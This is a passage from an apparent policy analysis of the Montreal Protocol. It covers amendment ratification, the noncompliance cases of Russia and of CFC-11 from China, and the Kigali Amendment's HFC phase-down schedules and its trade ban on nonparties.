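| London Amendment | 116 (71 per cent of parties) | 136 (80 per cent) |
| Copenhagen Amendment | 72 (44 per cent) | 99 (58 per cent) |
| Montreal Amendment | Adopted that year | 24 (14 per cent) |

The 1997 figures come from the OECD and the 1999 figures from DeSombre.

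These gaps also limited the reach of some adjustments. In Copenhagen, the parties brought forward the phase-out dates for carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, but the new dates did not bind parties that had not ratified the London Amendment, because they had no limits on the two chemicals to tighten.

The ban on trade with nonparties gave these members a reason to ratify, because from August 1993 they could no longer buy methyl chloroform from members that had accepted the limits on it.

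Countries were at first under little of this pressure to ratify the Copenhagen Amendment, because the trade bans on HCFCs and methyl bromide came years later. About seven years after each amendment was adopted, 71 per cent of parties had ratified the London Amendment but only 58 per cent the Copenhagen Amendment. The trade ban may explain some of the difference, but the London Amendment also contained the article on the Multilateral Fund, which gave developing countries another reason to ratify it.

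### Why governments accept limits they have not ratified

A government that ratifies the Protocol agrees in advance to adjustments it has not seen. It knows which chemicals they can affect, and the strictest possible adjustment is a complete ban on those chemicals. For the CFCs and halons covered in 1987, this risk was limited for most countries but serious for the chemicals' producers.

Methyl bromide shows how much limits can tighten after a chemical is listed. In 1992 the parties agreed only to freeze its consumption in developed countries. In 1995 they decided to end it by 2010, and in 1997 they brought that date forward to 2005, with exemptions for critical uses. Governments that foresee such steps have reason to resist the listing itself. At the 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, most developing countries warned that controls on methyl bromide could seriously harm their economies.

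Deciding by consensus also protects governments, because no country has to obey an adjustment it formally opposed, and a government with a serious problem can usually get it discussed before the others decide. But the possibility of a vote weakens a lone objector, who cannot be sure that the others will keep negotiating. A government may then join the consensus to get the best terms it can.

Several former communist countries, which counted as developed, joined the Copenhagen consensus even though the adjustments did not include the temporary exemptions they said they needed. They described their economic difficulties as serious and regretted that the other parties seemed unwilling to recognise a third group of countries. One of them, evidently Russia, said it would not object to stricter limits if it received special treatment.

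Developing countries were better protected because the London Amendment had promised them a separate review before any change to their schedule. In Copenhagen, many of them insisted that the new dates should not apply to them automatically, and wanted guaranteed supplies of CFCs at affordable prices while they could still use them. After the review they kept the London dates, as UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1995 in Vienna at the Seventh Meeting* (1995) records. Consensus in 1992 was probably much easier because developed countries were tightening the CFC limits mainly for themselves.

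Article 19 also allows a party to withdraw from the Protocol on a year's notice once it has been bound by the limits for four years. An adjustment takes effect six months after parties are notified of it, so a party that immediately gave notice of withdrawal would still have to comply for about six months. It would then face the trade ban on nonparties. No state has left, perhaps because the limits were acceptable or because leaving would have been expensive.

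### Did cheaper substitutes do the work?

Governments may have tightened the limits simply because doing so had become cheap. In 1987, American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year, and equipment worth more than $128 billion depended on them. In case studies cited by the OECD, industries argued that they had no acceptable substitutes and that any change would be slow and costly. Many then gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than anyone had predicted.

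In October 1986, the chemical company DuPont, the main American producer, announced that it could have substitutes on the market in volume within five years, given appropriate incentives. That meant late 1991, well before the first cut in the 1987 text. By 1992, the panels were reporting that eliminating the chemicals had become much cheaper than experts had estimated in 1989. At their meeting that year, the parties noted that all members that had reported their data had met or exceeded their obligations.

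If industry was three years ahead of the London schedule, it might have stopped using CFCs by about 1997 without any further decision. On that rough estimate, the Copenhagen adjustment brought the end of CFC use forward by only a year. The parties wrote exemptions for essential or critical uses where substitutes were missing. The procedure seems to have followed technology fairly closely, which was possible because the technical panels told governments which cuts industry could manage.

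The fall in costs was itself partly a result of the treaty. DuPont had made its forecast conditional on incentives, because a company has little reason to develop a more expensive refrigerant while its customers can keep buying CFCs. The 1987 limits meant there would be a market for substitutes, and the London phase-out meant a larger one. The panels then reported what companies had achieved, and governments used the reports to justify the next cut. Because stricter limits and cheaper substitutes reinforced each other, it is hard to say how much costs would have fallen without the treaty.

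Falling costs may have made tighter limits attractive to most governments, but the adjustment procedure made them law sooner, in eight to ten months instead of the two years or more that the London Amendment took. It also gave all developed countries the same deadlines. With an amendment, the 1996 CFC ban would have applied only in countries that had ratified it. The main producers might have ratified quickly, but any that delayed could have kept making CFCs legally for their home market and for other countries without a ban. A company investing in substitutes would then have had to guess when each competitor would face the ban.

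## Two breaches by members: Russia in the 1990s and CFC-11 from China

Russia stopped making and using CFCs about five years after the 1996 deadline for developed countries. In 2018, eight years after the ban began to apply in developing countries, scientists reported signs that somebody was still making CFC-11. A year later, others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The parties had written trade bans against states outside the Protocol, but they treated Russia and China much more gently.

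### The noncompliance procedure

Late in the 1987 negotiations, the United States proposed a detailed procedure for dealing with parties that broke the rules. Victor (1996) reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that some European participants thought this was a tactic to clutter the agenda. The negotiators had no time to settle the details, so they wrote a short Article 8 that left them for later. The parties adopted an interim procedure in 1990 and a fuller one in 1992.

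The current version is the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998). A case can start in three ways:

- Another party sends the Secretariat its concerns in writing, with supporting information. The accused party normally has three months to reply.
- The Secretariat notices a possible breach while preparing its reports and asks the party to explain. If that does not settle the matter, the Secretariat reports it.
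- A party concludes that it cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts" and explains why.

Each case goes to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten parties elected for two years with a balance between regions. The committee normally meets twice a year. It establishes the facts, looks for an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations. It can gather information inside a country only if that country's government invites it. A party whose case is under discussion may speak but may not help draft the recommendations.

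The committee decides nothing itself. Patrick Széll, the lawyer who chaired the group that drafted the procedure, explains in a passage reproduced by the OECD that the drafters did not want ten parties to have such power over all the others. Decisions belong to the Meeting of the Parties. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken*, which dates from 1992, gives the meeting three kinds of response:

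- assistance, including money, technology, training and help with collecting data
- cautions
- suspension of rights under the Protocol, including those that concern trade, production and access to the Multilateral Fund

Suspending a member's trading rights could leave it in much the same position as a nonparty under Article 4. But the list only gives measures that a meeting "might" take. Some governments, led by Norway, had wanted a tougher system. Victor explains that many developing countries had joined to avoid the trade bans without knowing how they would meet the limits, and the Protocol did not let them opt out of individual obligations. They therefore had good reason to resist strong penalties. The United States also lost enthusiasm for a tougher system because it did not want the committee to judge its payments to the Fund.

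In its early years the committee mostly pursued missing data. In 1993 it invited nine parties that had not reported their baselines to explain themselves. Six came, and five parties supplied the figures at the meeting or shortly before it. The committee recommended withdrawing Mauritania's Article 5 status, which would have ended its funding. Mauritania sent its data within days, but supplying figures costs much less than closing factories.

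### Russia admits it will miss the deadline

The Soviet Union joined the Protocol in November 1988 as a developed country and a major CFC producer. It broke up in December 1991, and within a month Russia ratified the London Amendment. Russia had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment by mid-1996, but the earlier CFC deadline agreed in Copenhagen was an adjustment, so it bound Russia without ratification. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, notes that these obligations grew stricter while Russia's economy and political institutions were collapsing.

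Russia also mattered to its neighbours' compliance. It was the region's only producer of the controlled chemicals, used more than 60 per cent of them, and was the main supplier to at least twenty formerly communist countries.

In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine jointly warned that they might miss the 1996 deadline. They wanted the Meeting of the Parties to give them five more years, but their request went to the Implementation Committee, which treated it as a case the five had brought against themselves.

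The committee split the request into separate cases and refused to write new deadlines for individual countries. Poland and Bulgaria seemed likely to comply with little delay. The committee asked the other three for plans to return to compliance and found those plans inadequate. Russia had ignored repeated requests for its baseline data, or even estimates. It supplied the full data only when the committee refused to approve a plan without them.

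### The disputed decision of 1995

The parties took up the committee's recommendations in Vienna in December 1995. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, they noted that Russia was still in compliance but would probably not comply in 1996. They asked for annual progress reports and for details of how Russia would enforce its trade rules. They also recommended international aid, on the condition that Russia settle any questions with the committee.

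The hardest argument was over exports. Russia planned to recover CFCs from old equipment and sell them abroad for hard currency. The committee had proposed a ban on some Russian exports, and several developing countries wanted a stricter one. In the final text, the parties allowed Russia to supply former Soviet republics that belonged to the Commonwealth of Independent States and counted as developed countries, provided it ensured that they did not resell the chemicals. The text did not make clear whether Russia could sell directly to developing countries for their basic domestic needs.

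Russia objected, but the chair declared the decision adopted by consensus, which Victor calls unusual. The parties had shown that a country under review could not block a decision about itself. Victor doubts that Russia's dissent mattered much in practice, because the decision also gave other governments grounds to refuse Russian shipments. He suggests that, on one reading of the text, this was the first time the parties had imposed substantial trade sanctions.

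### Aid, missed targets and closed factories

Russia was not a developing country, so it could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. It was supposed to pay into the Fund, but by April 1996 it was more than $54 million behind. Its representatives argued that Russia was poorer than many of the countries it had to help. The committee never raised the debt. Victor thinks that doing so might have discouraged Russia and its neighbours from reporting their other problems.

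The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate fund run with the World Bank and two UN agencies, stepped in to pay for projects, but only in countries that had ratified the London Amendment. Before approving further projects in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, it wanted the committee and the Meeting of the Parties to endorse those countries' plans. The committee, which had no money of its own, could now delay GEF funding.

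The figures in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, adopted in November 1998, show how far Russia had come:

| Russian CFCs | ODP tonnes |
|---|---|
| Consumption in 1995 | 20,990 |
| Consumption in 1996 | 12,345 |
| Production in 1996 | 16,770 |
| Production allowed by Russia's own plan | 28,000 |
| Consumption promised for 1999, for the five original CFCs | 6,280 |

A month earlier, Russia and donors had signed an initiative to close the factories. Russia promised to end production of CFCs and halons by 1 June 2000. The parties agreed to treat it as a member in good standing while it kept its promises, and to continue its aid. They also issued a formal caution that if Russia failed to keep them, they would consider suspending some of its rights, possibly including trade.

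The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35* records that Russia missed its targets for both 1999 and 2000. By the time of the decision, data for 2001 showed that Russia had stopped producing and consuming CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and the parties commended its efforts. In 1995 Russia had asked for five extra years to comply. The parties never granted them, but Russia took about that long.

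edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants* reports a $26.2 million grant agreement between the World Bank and Russia. The GEF supplied $8.5 million of this, and ten governments the rest. Most of the money was to compensate seven companies for closing their plants. Together, these companies had 47 per cent of the world's latent capacity for making ozone-depleting substances. The grant came to about $1.56 for each kilogram of CFCs that Russia had made in 1996.

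### What pressure did and what payment did

Pressure probably had its greatest effect on Russia's exports. From July 1996 Russia exported controlled substances, including recycled ones, only to Article 5 parties and the Commonwealth of Independent States. It lost sales in developed countries as a result, and no donor paid it specifically to give them up. Russia also sent the committee detailed records of its 1996 trade, which other governments could check against their own.

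Payment explains the closures better. Russian plants could still sell to developing countries, where CFCs were legal until 2010, so their owners would lose sales by closing. Russia missed its targets in the two years after the caution, and the parties did not suspend its rights at that time. The plants closed after donors agreed to compensate their owners.

Neither explains the 41 per cent drop in CFC consumption between 1995 and 1996, which came before the closure programme. Russia's shrinking economy probably accounts for part of it. Production in 1996 was already 40 per cent below the limit in Russia's own plan, so either demand had collapsed or the limit had been set high.

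Pressure and payment also reinforced each other. Russia produced its baseline data when it needed the committee's approval to get the money. A caution alone might have achieved little. But if donors had paid without asking the committee, they would have had less assurance that Russia was closing its plants, and no agreed way to stop paying if it was not.

### Article 4A and the licensing rule

In 1997 the parties turned part of their response to Russia into a general rule. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4A*, a party that cannot stop producing a chemical for its own use by its deadline must ban exports of used, recycled and reclaimed supplies of it, except for destruction.

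Some countries still made the chemicals, and the parties wanted to stop smugglers there from exporting new supplies labelled as recycled. They also wanted recycled supplies to stay in those countries, where they could replace new production.

Article 4A's export ban applies without a decision by a meeting of the parties, so it is closer to an automatic penalty than anything else they have adopted for members. But it covers only the exports most likely to hide illegal trade. Read literally, it also applies only to a party that has taken "all practicable steps" to comply, not to one that has made no effort.

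The licensing rule agreed at the same meeting was due to take effect in early 2000, though developing countries could wait until 2002 for methyl bromide and 2005 for HCFCs. If an exporting country licenses 100 tonnes for a neighbour and the neighbour records only 60, officials know that 40 tonnes are missing.

The parties refused to ban trade with members that had no licensing system. The OECD does not explain why, but many governments were already struggling with simpler paperwork. By August 1997 only 43 parties had reported their data for 1996. A trade ban might have mainly hit countries with weak administrations and pushed some of their legal trade onto the black market.

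### Finding CFC-11 in the air

CFC-11 was once a standard gas for blowing insulating foam. Reported world production was close to zero for several years before the 2010 ban. Old foam and equipment still leaked CFC-11, but those emissions should have declined slowly.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American weather agency NOAA and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. The amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half.

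Nobody can measure every leak, so scientists work backwards from the air. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys roughly a fiftieth of the world's CFC-11 each year. If the total falls by less than that, emissions must have made up the difference:

emissions = natural loss − fall in the total

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes and loses 110,000 tonnes a year.

- If the total falls by 50,000 tonnes, emissions were 60,000 tonnes.
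- If it falls by only 35,000 tonnes, emissions were 75,000 tonnes.

The main uncertainty in the estimate is the natural loss, which depends on how quickly air circulates through the stratosphere. Using more detailed models, Montzka's team found that changes in this circulation might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. Other evidence pointed to a new source. The difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, as it would if emissions in the north had increased. CFC-11 had also begun to arrive in Hawaii together with other industrial chemicals.

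Remote stations are good for measuring the world total but poor at locating a source. To locate one, scientists need frequent readings from stations downwind of industrial regions. Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, in southern Japan, are well placed to catch air from eastern China. Their CFC-11 readings stay at background levels when the wind blows from the open ocean and jump when it blows from an area that is emitting the gas.

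A transport model uses weather records to calculate where the air had been before each reading. Researchers then look for the map of emissions that best reproduces all the measurements. The emissions behind a single high reading could have come from many places, but thousands of readings under different winds narrow the possibilities.

In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions from eastern mainland China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, with a standard deviation of 3,000. The increase, most of which came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The researchers could not say where the rest came from because much of the world had no suitable station nearby.

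### China's response and the later fall

China's environment ministry said it would not tolerate illegal production. Its inspectors visited more than a thousand companies, found CFC-11 at a small number of them, and shut down some illegal production sites. The quantities they found were far too small to explain thousands of tonnes of emissions a year. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that 18 Chinese companies admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. China also tightened its supervision of carbon tetrachloride, which factories use to make CFC-11, and said it would set up its own network of monitoring stations.

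The emissions then fell quickly. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that world emissions had dropped by 18,000 (±6,000) tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 (±10,000) tonnes, about their 2008–12 level. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions had fallen to 5,000 (±1,000) tonnes in 2019, no higher than before the rise.

Publicity and inspections probably helped, but some of the decline in CFC-11 production may have begun before the first study appeared. Park's team found that emissions of two related chemicals had started falling one to two years before those of CFC-11, and concluded that production had declined during 2017 and 2018.

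The illegal production will also keep causing emissions for decades. Park's team estimated that foam and other products in eastern China could hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than they did before 2013.

### No finding of noncompliance

At their meeting in Quito in November 2018, the parties expressed serious concern about the emissions, asked their expert panels to investigate and urged governments to share what they knew. They did not name China in the decision. No government brought a case against China under the noncompliance procedure, and the parties never formally found it in noncompliance over CFC-11.

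Lundberg and colleagues cite the 2019 study as evidence that China increased its production and use of CFC-11 in violation of its commitments. The study gives new production as the likely cause, but it measured emissions, while the Protocol limits production and consumption. An extra 7,000 tonnes in the air could come from a larger amount of new CFC-11, most of which is still in foam. Estimating production from emissions therefore requires assumptions that a government could dispute.

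The committee also works mainly from the figures that governments report, and China's reports could not include illegal production that its officials did not know about. Their ignorance would not necessarily excuse China, because the Protocol requires each party to ensure that production within its territory stays within the limit, whoever the producer is. But someone would have had to bring the case, and governments that wanted China to investigate may have thought a formal accusation would make it less willing to do so.

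### Automatic for outsiders, discretionary for members

A member can keep trading in controlled chemicals unless the parties agree to suspend that trade, whereas a nonparty is cut off from it unless the parties agree that the nonparty meets the limits.

In 1996, parties could not legally sell CFCs to a country outside the Protocol, even a small one. Russia, a party, made nearly 17,000 tonnes of CFCs that year, after its deadline had passed, yet the parties recommended that it receive aid. They have been lenient even when a member traded with a nonparty. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27* records that Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs to a nonparty in 2009, in breach of Article 4. The parties decided that no further action was necessary because Russia had since tightened its rules.

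An outsider could fairly call this a double standard, since a tonne of CFCs does the same damage whoever makes it. Széll defends the gentler approach by arguing that members often break their obligations because of technical, administrative or economic problems. He adds that "the ozone layer would be the loser" if members felt they were on trial and became defensive.

The best support for this view is that governments report themselves. Russia and its four neighbours came forward before missing the 1996 deadline, which gave the parties time to arrange aid. Governments continue to do this. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, a 2025 entry records that Israel admitted using 4.33 ODP tonnes of HCFCs the year before, against a limit of 1.6. Israel would have had less reason to volunteer this if the usual response were a trade ban.

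Victor adds that if the parties cut off funding too readily, a critical group of developing countries might leave and produce the chemicals outside the treaty. *New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy* argues that newer noncompliance procedures are legitimate because they help states comply and because they rule out radical suspensions of states' rights.

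But leniency encourages honesty only if a government knows about a breach and is willing to admit it. The CFC-11 breach was discovered through measurements, and the companies responsible had strong reasons not to disclose it. Victor also finds that leniency works better when backed by a threat, as it was with Mauritania. The parties kept such a threat in reserve for Russia but weakened it by letting two missed targets pass.

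Evidence from trade agreements suggests that penalties may matter less than one would expect. Lundberg and colleagues studied regional trade deals, 44 of which contain commitments on ozone-depleting substances. New deals without such commitments led countries to use more of the chemicals, though usually within their Montreal limits. The commitments offset much of this increase and worked about as well when the deal provided no way to enforce them. These results are weak evidence about deliberate cheating, because most of the countries were already doing better than the Protocol required.

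### Monitoring gaps and proposals for enforcement

The CFC-11 discovery led the Secretariat to review the Protocol's institutions in 2019, and the parties have discussed reforms since 2020. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025), their decisions so far have mainly concerned sharing information about illegal trade and filling gaps in atmospheric monitoring. The attribution to China depended on two monitoring stations that happened to be downwind. A similar factory in a region without a station might add to global emissions for years before anyone could locate it.

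The records on the ground have gaps as well. In 2025 the Secretariat reviewed 100 national licensing systems:

| Feature | Systems out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reporting is explicitly mandatory | 79 |
| Exports explicitly require a licence | 70 |
| Each shipment needs its own licence | 29 |
| Fully electronic and linked to customs | 25 |
| Goods in transit are covered | About 25 |

The 30 licensing systems that do not mention export licences may not meet a binding rule. But a party only has to report that it has set up a system, and nobody independently checks whether it works. Each year since 2019, between 79 and 87 parties have not reported where their imports came from, which is voluntary. Without this information, officials cannot match one country's exports with another's imports.

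The campaign group wants the parties to set minimum standards for licensing and review national systems regularly. It also proposes requiring exporters to get the importing country's consent before each shipment, with a central database linking the records, and banning disposable gas cylinders worldwide. Smugglers favour these cylinders, which usually release their last few per cent of gas when discarded.

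These measures would make it harder to move illegal chemicals across borders, but they would probably have done little about the CFC-11 in eastern China if, as seems likely, factories made it and foam companies used it within the country. Catching that kind of breach takes closer tracking of raw materials such as carbon tetrachloride, domestic inspections, and monitoring stations downwind.

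## The Kigali Amendment: the same devices applied to HFCs

In October 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone. As with CFCs, they gave developing countries later deadlines and help from the Multilateral Fund. They also agreed to ban HFC trade with nonparties from 2033. Nearly nine in ten parties have ratified the amendment without the ban in force, which makes it a useful test of how much such bans matter.

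### Why an ozone treaty covers climate gases

Manufacturers adopted HFCs because they could replace CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners without harming the ozone layer. But over a century, many HFCs warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. As use of HFCs grew, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed in 2009 that the Protocol control them, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). Full compliance with the Kigali Amendment could avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

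India, China and the Gulf states argued for years that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties, which already covered HFC emissions. The case for using the ozone treaty was practical, because it had driven industry to HFCs and its experts, customs licences and Fund already covered the companies that made and used them. The amendment states that HFCs also remain subject to the climate treaties.

HFCs were new to the treaty, so the parties had to add them by amendment, listing eighteen in a new annex. Now that the gases are listed, the parties can tighten the limits by adjustment for every country that has ratified the amendment.

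### The three schedules

The *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) gives each HFC a global warming potential, the warming that a tonne causes over a century compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, has a value of 1,430 and HFC-32 a value of 675. The amendment measures HFCs in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, calculated by multiplying the tonnes of each gas by its value.

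| | Developed countries | Main Article 5 group | Later Article 5 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC baseline years | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze at baseline | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | To 90% in 2019 | To 90% in 2029 | To 90% in 2032 |
| Later cuts | To 60% in 2024, 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034 | To 70% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | To 80% in 2037, 70% in 2042 |
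| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

None of the schedules reaches zero, so diplomats call this a "phase-down". The later group has by far the steepest final step, from 70 per cent of its baseline in 2046 to 15 per cent in 2047. Its governments may find that step hard unless they have already cut HFCs well below their limits.

Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, former Soviet republics that count as developed countries, got slightly easier terms. They may add 25 per cent of their HCFC baseline when calculating their HFC baseline, and their first limits were 95 per cent of the resulting baseline from 2020 and 65 per cent from 2025. From 2029 they have the same limits as the other developed countries.

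The baseline includes an HCFC share because many factories still had to give up HCFCs, often by switching to HFCs. A baseline based only on past HFC use would have left them little room to switch. Suppose a country in the main group used an average of 4,000 tonnes of HFC-134a in 2020–22 and had a 2009–10 HCFC baseline of 3,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, which has a global warming potential of 1,810.

- HFCs: 4,000 × 1,430 = 5.72 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent
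- HCFC share: 65% × 3,000 × 1,810 = 3.53 million
- Baseline: 9.25 million
- Limit from 2029: 8.32 million
- Limit from 2045: 1.85 million

At the freeze in 2024, this country could use almost 6,500 tonnes of HFC-134a, over 60 per cent more than before. From 2045 it could use only about 1,300 tonnes of HFC-134a, or about 2,700 tonnes of HFC-32 instead.

As with CFCs, developing countries could raise their later limits by using more in the baseline years. The incentive is stronger for HFCs because the cuts are slower. An extra tonne in the main group's baseline average allows about 16 more tonnes between 2024 and 2044, compared with about seven under the CFC schedule. HFCs also have no ceiling per person. The later group's baseline period ends in December 2026.

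### Hot countries and the later group

The amendment lets the parties decide which developing countries may use the later schedule. In a separate decision in Kigali, they chose ten: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

Gulf governments doubted that the substitutes would cool buildings well in extreme heat. India was more concerned about growth, since few of its households yet had air conditioning, and had earlier proposed a 2031 freeze for developing countries. The Indian Express reports that the country's demand for cooling will more than double by 2035 under current policies. The baseline years therefore mattered a great deal, because a 2024–26 baseline captures more of that growth than a 2020–22 one.

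Developing countries with very hot climates can also claim an exemption for certain types of air conditioner. To qualify, a country must have at least two months a year, averaged over ten years, in which the mean daily high is above 35°C. The parties listed 34 countries that met this test, including every member of the later group except India. Many of the others are in Africa and follow the main schedule. The exemption lets a country keep using HFCs where it lacks a workable substitute, without delaying its limits on other uses.

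### A trade ban that starts in 2033

The current Article 4, published by UNEP, prohibits trade in HFCs with nonparties "upon entry into force of this paragraph". The rest of the amendment entered into force in 2019, but its Article IV sets a later date for all the changes to the trade rules. They take effect on 1 January 2033 if at least seventy states have ratified the amendment by then, or ninety days after the seventieth ratification if that comes later. The European Union's own ratification does not count towards the seventy.

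The parties met this condition almost fourteen years early. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists 64 states and the European Union as having ratified by the end of 2018. Montenegro became the seventieth state to ratify on 23 April 2019.

The HFC ban is also narrower than the CFC ban, because it covers the gases but not products that contain them. Even after 2033, a country outside the amendment could sell HFC-filled air conditioners to the parties. The rule against new public subsidies for exporting production technology to nonparties will not cover HFCs until 2033 either.

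The parties banned CFC imports from nonparties a year after the Protocol took effect, but they delayed the HFC trade ban much longer. The reduction schedules may explain the delay, since the later group of developing countries has its first reduction in 2032. An earlier ban could have cut off developing countries for not accepting limits that did not yet require anything of them.

### Ratification before any ban

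The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) gives the date on which each party ratified. These running totals come from its dates, with allAfrica's figure for November 2026 added:

| Date | Parties that had ratified |
|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 65 |
| End of 2020 | 112 |
| End of 2022 | 146 |
| End of 2024 | 163 |
| October 2025 | 169 |
| November 2026 | 176 of 198 |

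The European Union and 175 states ratified the Kigali Amendment more than six years before its ban on trade with nonparties could affect them. Seven years after the parties adopted the amendment, 78 per cent of them had ratified it. After about the same time, 71 per cent had ratified the London Amendment, although its trade ban had applied since 1993, and 58 per cent had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment.

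The comparison is slightly biased in Kigali's favor, because many countries in the 1990s were still joining the Protocol itself and had several texts to ratify at once. Even so, it shows that a treaty can attract broad participation without a trade ban in force.

The threat of a future ban is harder to rule out as a reason for ratifying. Countries know that if they stay out, parties will stop selling them HFCs and buying HFCs from them in 2033. Companies that supported ratification used this argument in Washington. But a government worried only about the ban could have waited until 2032, and the busiest year for ratifications so far was 2018, with 42. The ban gives the remaining countries a reason to ratify eventually, but it doesn't easily explain why so many ratified early.

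Money probably explains more in developing countries. A government that has not accepted the HFC limits has little claim to money from the Fund for meeting them. Many rich countries had already decided to act. The European Union had been reducing its supply of HFCs under its own law since 2015, so ratifying committed it to little new. In Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10*, Durwood Zaelke, president of the advocacy group IGSD, credits binding schedules, longer timetables and the Fund.

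This does not prove that the original bans were unnecessary. By 2016 every state belonged to the Protocol, and developing countries had seen the Fund pay for two decades, so they had much less reason to doubt the offer than India and China had in 1989.

Ravindran and Aggarwal (2021), in *Kigali Amendment*, asked whether non-participation and slow compliance had put the treaty at risk. The United States, Brazil, Indonesia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have all ratified since. So have most members of the later group, though its Gulf states ratified only in 2024 or 2025, and Pakistan only in October 2025.

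According to allAfrica, the 22 parties still outside the amendment include Iran, Iraq and Qatar, which belong to the later group. Several others, such as Afghanistan, Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen, have been at war or in political turmoil. Comparing the lists shows that seven parties ratified between the end of October 2025 and November 2026: Azerbaijan, Haiti, Israel, Madagascar, Malta, Mauritania and South Sudan.

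### China, India and the United States

China accepted the amendment on 17 June 2021, India ratified it on 27 September 2021, and the United States did so on 31 October 2022. China's decision mattered most for supply. NRDC's *China Accepts Kigali Amendment, Will Phase Down HFCs* (2021) describes the country as the world's largest producer of fluorochemicals, the family that includes HFCs. China follows the main schedule, with a freeze in 2024, four years before India's.

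Before the United States joined the Kigali Amendment, Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020, which reduces the amount of HFCs that companies may make or import. President Biden sent the amendment to the Senate in November 2021 (Congressional Record, 2021), and the Senate approved it in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

Before that vote, the senators agreed by 96 to 0 to declare that China is not a developing country. They also instructed the administration to propose removing China from the Protocol's list of developing countries. They objected that China, the world's second-largest economy, could compete with American companies while facing weaker limits and receiving money from the Fund. Between 2024 and 2028, for example, China may consume 100 per cent of its baseline and the United States only 60 per cent.

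Article 5 gives this argument little support, because its threshold depends on past use of CFCs and halons, not on income. The article also does not say that a country loses its status when it becomes rich. The parties could revise their list, but they normally decide by consensus, so China could block a change. Singapore and South Korea also have Article 5 status, although their incomes per person are much higher than China's, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were even allowed the later schedule.

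The Americans can reply that these countries are small, unlike China. Changing China's status would also turn it from a recipient of the Fund's money into one of its largest donors, because the Fund uses the same scale as the UN budget, of which China pays about a fifth. But China, which remains an Article 5 party, accepted the amendment on the terms agreed in 2016. If the parties took those terms away, other developing countries might wonder how safe their own deadlines were.

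### Less money and looser American rules

At the parties' meeting in November 2025, the United States argued repeatedly that the last replenishment of the Fund had been too high. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the United States also said the Fund's Executive Committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of the money.

The parties met again in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026 and agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–29, the Ozone Secretariat reports. Only $360 million of this is new, and the rest is left over from earlier budgets. The total is 28 per cent below the previous budget and covers 41 to 57 per cent of what the expert panel had estimated.

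The Secretariat calls the support "adequate". The American complaint has some merit, since the $335 million left over equals about a third of the previous budget. But the new period includes 2029, when the main group must make its first cut. By the time of the meeting, the Fund had approved 91 national plans for HFCs, which governments now have to carry out. If the money runs short, the protection in Article 5 for developing countries that receive too little help also covers the HFC limits.

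The parties also discussed HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. It has a global warming potential of 14,800, and since 2020 the amendment has required factories to destroy it "to the extent practicable". Atmospheric measurements show much higher emissions than governments report. The parties encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked their scientists for more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger licensing, and put off the licensing question for another year.

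The Trump administration has loosened US rules on HFCs without leaving the amendment. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) delayed limits on the gases that companies may use in new equipment. Under the previous rule, new supermarket systems would soon have been limited to refrigerants with a global warming potential below 150 or 300, depending on the system. According to National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026), the limit will be 1,400 until 2032. The EPA said all its changes, including a planned exemption from leak rules for refrigerated transport, would save $2.4 billion.

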